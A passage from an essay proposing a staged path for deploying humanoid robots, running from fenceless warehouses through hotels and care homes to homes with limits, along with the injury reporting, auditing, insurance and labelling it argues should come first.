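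Driverless car makers have also had more time and money than humanoid makers. Erikk Cass of iMerit told Koetsier that they have spent billions of dollars and more than a decade on systems that feed every failure back into development, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind.

### Four steps towards the kitchen

Both precedents began in a restricted setting and expanded as evidence accumulated. For strong robots, a sensible order would be factories and warehouses without fences, then hotels and care homes with staff, then homes with strict limits, and finally wider home use.

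**Factories and warehouses without fences.** Before robots work without fences, they need operating hours behind barriers to show how often they fall or drop things. People mind robots least in these workplaces. Semafor's *Americans worry robots will take jobs but not theirs, survey shows* reports that most Americans would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% with robots at the self-checkout. A warehouse is also the best place to measure how often a humanoid falls while stopping, because staff can clear the floor and repeat the stop thousands of times.

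It could also test the robot's predictions. Pagliarani and colleagues express the safety margin of a contact as one minus the actual force divided by the permitted force, so 77 newtons against a limit of 110 leaves a margin of 0.3. Before each movement, the robot predicts a margin, and the actual margin should be lower than predicted no more than, say, 5% of the time. If it is lower in 20% of trials with dummies, the robot's predictions are overconfident and it shouldn't operate near people.

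A robot in a staffed hotel or care home needs a measured failure rate for its stop function, since guests and residents won't know to keep clear. Hotels should come first, because an empty guest room is very like a home, with a bed, a bathroom, trailing cables and other people's clothes on the floor. A robot can practise there behind a locked door, then move on to corridors where children run about, with an employee nearby.

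Care homes are harder because the residents are frail and people are wary of robot caregivers. *People are warming up to robots at work* (Hale, 2026) reports growing support for robots in workplaces but low trust in them for caregiving, and most people say they would not want a robot to care for them. Carrying linen and meal trays would be a better first job for robots there than helping people out of bed. Staff could also watch for six months to see whether residents start leaning on the robot's arm, which no laboratory test would reveal.

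**Homes with strict limits.** The maker would limit the robot's tasks, speed and rooms, and the robot would have to enforce those limits itself. It might carry laundry and tidy floors, move very slowly when anyone is within reach, and stay off the stairs and out of the bathroom. The maker should deliberately include some difficult homes among the first. About 205 homes with toddlers, each using the robot for four hours a day, would supply 300,000 relevant hours in a year.

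Renting would suit this step, because the company keeps the machine and can inspect it. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began renting cleaning robots to residents for $30 an hour in August 2026, in a pilot open to 1,000 homes, according to Live Science's *Have your say*. The pilot could reveal common problems quickly, but not rare injuries. If all 1,000 homes rented a robot for two hours a week, reaching 3 million hours would take about 29 years.

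**Wider use at home.** The maker loosens one limit at a time, perhaps starting with bedrooms, then stairs, then the hob. Each new use needs its own safety record, because a million hours of folding towels are no evidence that a robot can fry food safely. If cooking goes wrong, a regulator could withdraw permission for cooking but still allow laundry, much as California can narrow the conditions on a driverless car permit.

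Some companies are already ahead of this order. UniX AI, a Chinese firm, has announced commercial deliveries of Panther, a wheeled humanoid that fries eggs. An authority that wanted to enforce these steps would have to apply the third step's limits to robots already on sale.

The tests that no standard yet supplies fit into this order as follows:

| Missing test | Where to develop it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
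| Staying upright while stopping | Warehouses | Staff can clear the floor and repeat the stop |
| Safe force on frail people | Laboratories, then care homes | Adults can consent to gentle contact |
| Finding a child under a blanket | Staged homes with dummies | No child has to be near the robot |
| Recognizing a dangerous request | Staged kitchens, then hotels | A tester can replace the chemicals with water |
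| People staying careful after six months | Hotels and care homes | The same staff see the same robot every day |

Each test also has to measure whether the robot finishes its tasks. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a safety layer that recorded no violations because it had stopped the robot from completing any task. If a test measured only violations, a maker could pass it with a robot that never moved, then loosen the safety layer when customers complained. Robotics has no established equivalent of the hard pass-or-fail check that software teams often run before each release, according to *ROBOGATE* (2026), but these tests could become one.

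### What should exist before the third step

Accident reporting has to come first, because operating hours can't show how safe a robot is unless injuries are also counted. Makers should report every injury that needs medical care, together with the software version and the total hours that version has run. Hospital data would most likely miss the first dozen injuries, because the US consumer safety agency collects injury records from only about 100 of the country's roughly 5,000 emergency departments. Warehouse employers already record injuries, so makers could develop the reporting form in warehouses and then use it in homes.

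Outside auditors then need to check the claims. They could confirm that the hours are real, that the maker didn't quietly leave out the homes with toddlers, and that the final test was new to the robot. The last of these is easy to get wrong because, as *Who Improves the Robot?* notes, a test can no longer serve as an untouched final evaluation once its results have influenced development. Axelsson and colleagues found plenty of auditing services for ordinary AI software but few for robots, so someone will have to build up robot auditing, perhaps the laboratories that already certify industrial machines.

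The EU requires at least five years of software support, but that rule does little for owners if the maker goes bankrupt. Support therefore needs a guarantee that outlasts the maker, and the money for it could be set aside when each robot is sold. If updates for 10,000 robots cost $2 million a year, five years of support comes to $1,000 per robot, or 5% of NEO's price. Some faults also need physical repair, and *Physical AI* points out that worn brakes, gearboxes and batteries may require the maker to find the affected owners, restrict what the robot does, and repair or recall it. Finding the owners requires a register, which can easily become out of date when a robot is sold second-hand.

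Insurance premiums would depend on the robots' safety record. An insurer that assumes the highest injury rate consistent with the evidence, $2 million per serious injury and 1,000 hours of use a year would charge $20,000 per robot per year after 300,000 hours without a serious injury, and $2,000 after 3 million. Makers would then have a financial reason to collect hours and report them honestly. No insurer can price the first thousand robots, so a pool that all makers pay into could cover them until the record is long enough.

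A label should come last, once there are test results to put on it. There is demand for one, and in a Bitkom survey, 91% of German smart-home users said a good test result matters when they choose a product, compared with 77% for brand and 76% for price. People often care more about price in the shop than in a survey, but 91% is still high.

For each chore, the label should show whether the robot passed testing and who was in the room, for example "carrying laundry, toddlers present" or "hot liquids, not tested". It should also give the software version and the date when support ends. A single grade or star rating would encourage the family to trust the robot as much with boiling oil as with towels. The label has to appear in the app as well as on the box, so that it can change when the software does.

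### Can only homes teach a robot to be safe in homes?

Companies that sell to homes now are betting on a different order. Radka and colleagues quote 1X's slogan that it "bets on the home". The argument for this order is that a robot learns from what it encounters, and a warehouse rarely exposes it to toddlers, elderly people or pets. On this view, years of working among trained adults would do little to prepare a robot for homes, and families who could use its help would go without it in the meantime.

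Much of this is right. Only hours in homes can ultimately support a claim about how robots perform there, so the third step can't be skipped or simulated. But waiting also has a downside for people who struggle to do their own laundry, who are often the ones these robots could help most.

But the same hours in homes can't easily be used both to train a robot and to show that it is safe. Whenever the maker retrains the controller on data from homes and sends out an update, much of the safety record has to be built up again. A company that did this continuously would always be selling a version with a short record.

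Sending robots straight into homes also exposes families to their early mistakes. If 10,000 robots each worked four hours a day in homes and caused one serious injury per 20,000 hours, they would injure about 730 people in the first year. If practice in warehouses and hotels had first cut the rate to a tenth, they would injure about 73. Nobody knows how much practice elsewhere would cut the rate. But robots can fall over, misjudge a stop or grip too hard anywhere, and it's better to find these problems where everyone nearby is an adult who can get out of the way.

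A fair test of the rival view would compare a robot trained mostly in homes with one trained mostly in workplaces, using the same staged kitchen with a child-sized dummy on the floor. If the home-trained robot did much better, the earlier steps would be worth less than this order implies.

The order also depends on the robot. Pagliarani and colleagues note that more than 50 million Roombas have worked in private homes. Robot vacuums did not have to work in warehouses first, because one that bumps into a toddler does little harm. A light, wheeled machine with an arm too weak to hurt a child could reasonably start at the third step, but a 30-kilogram, two-legged humanoid should not.
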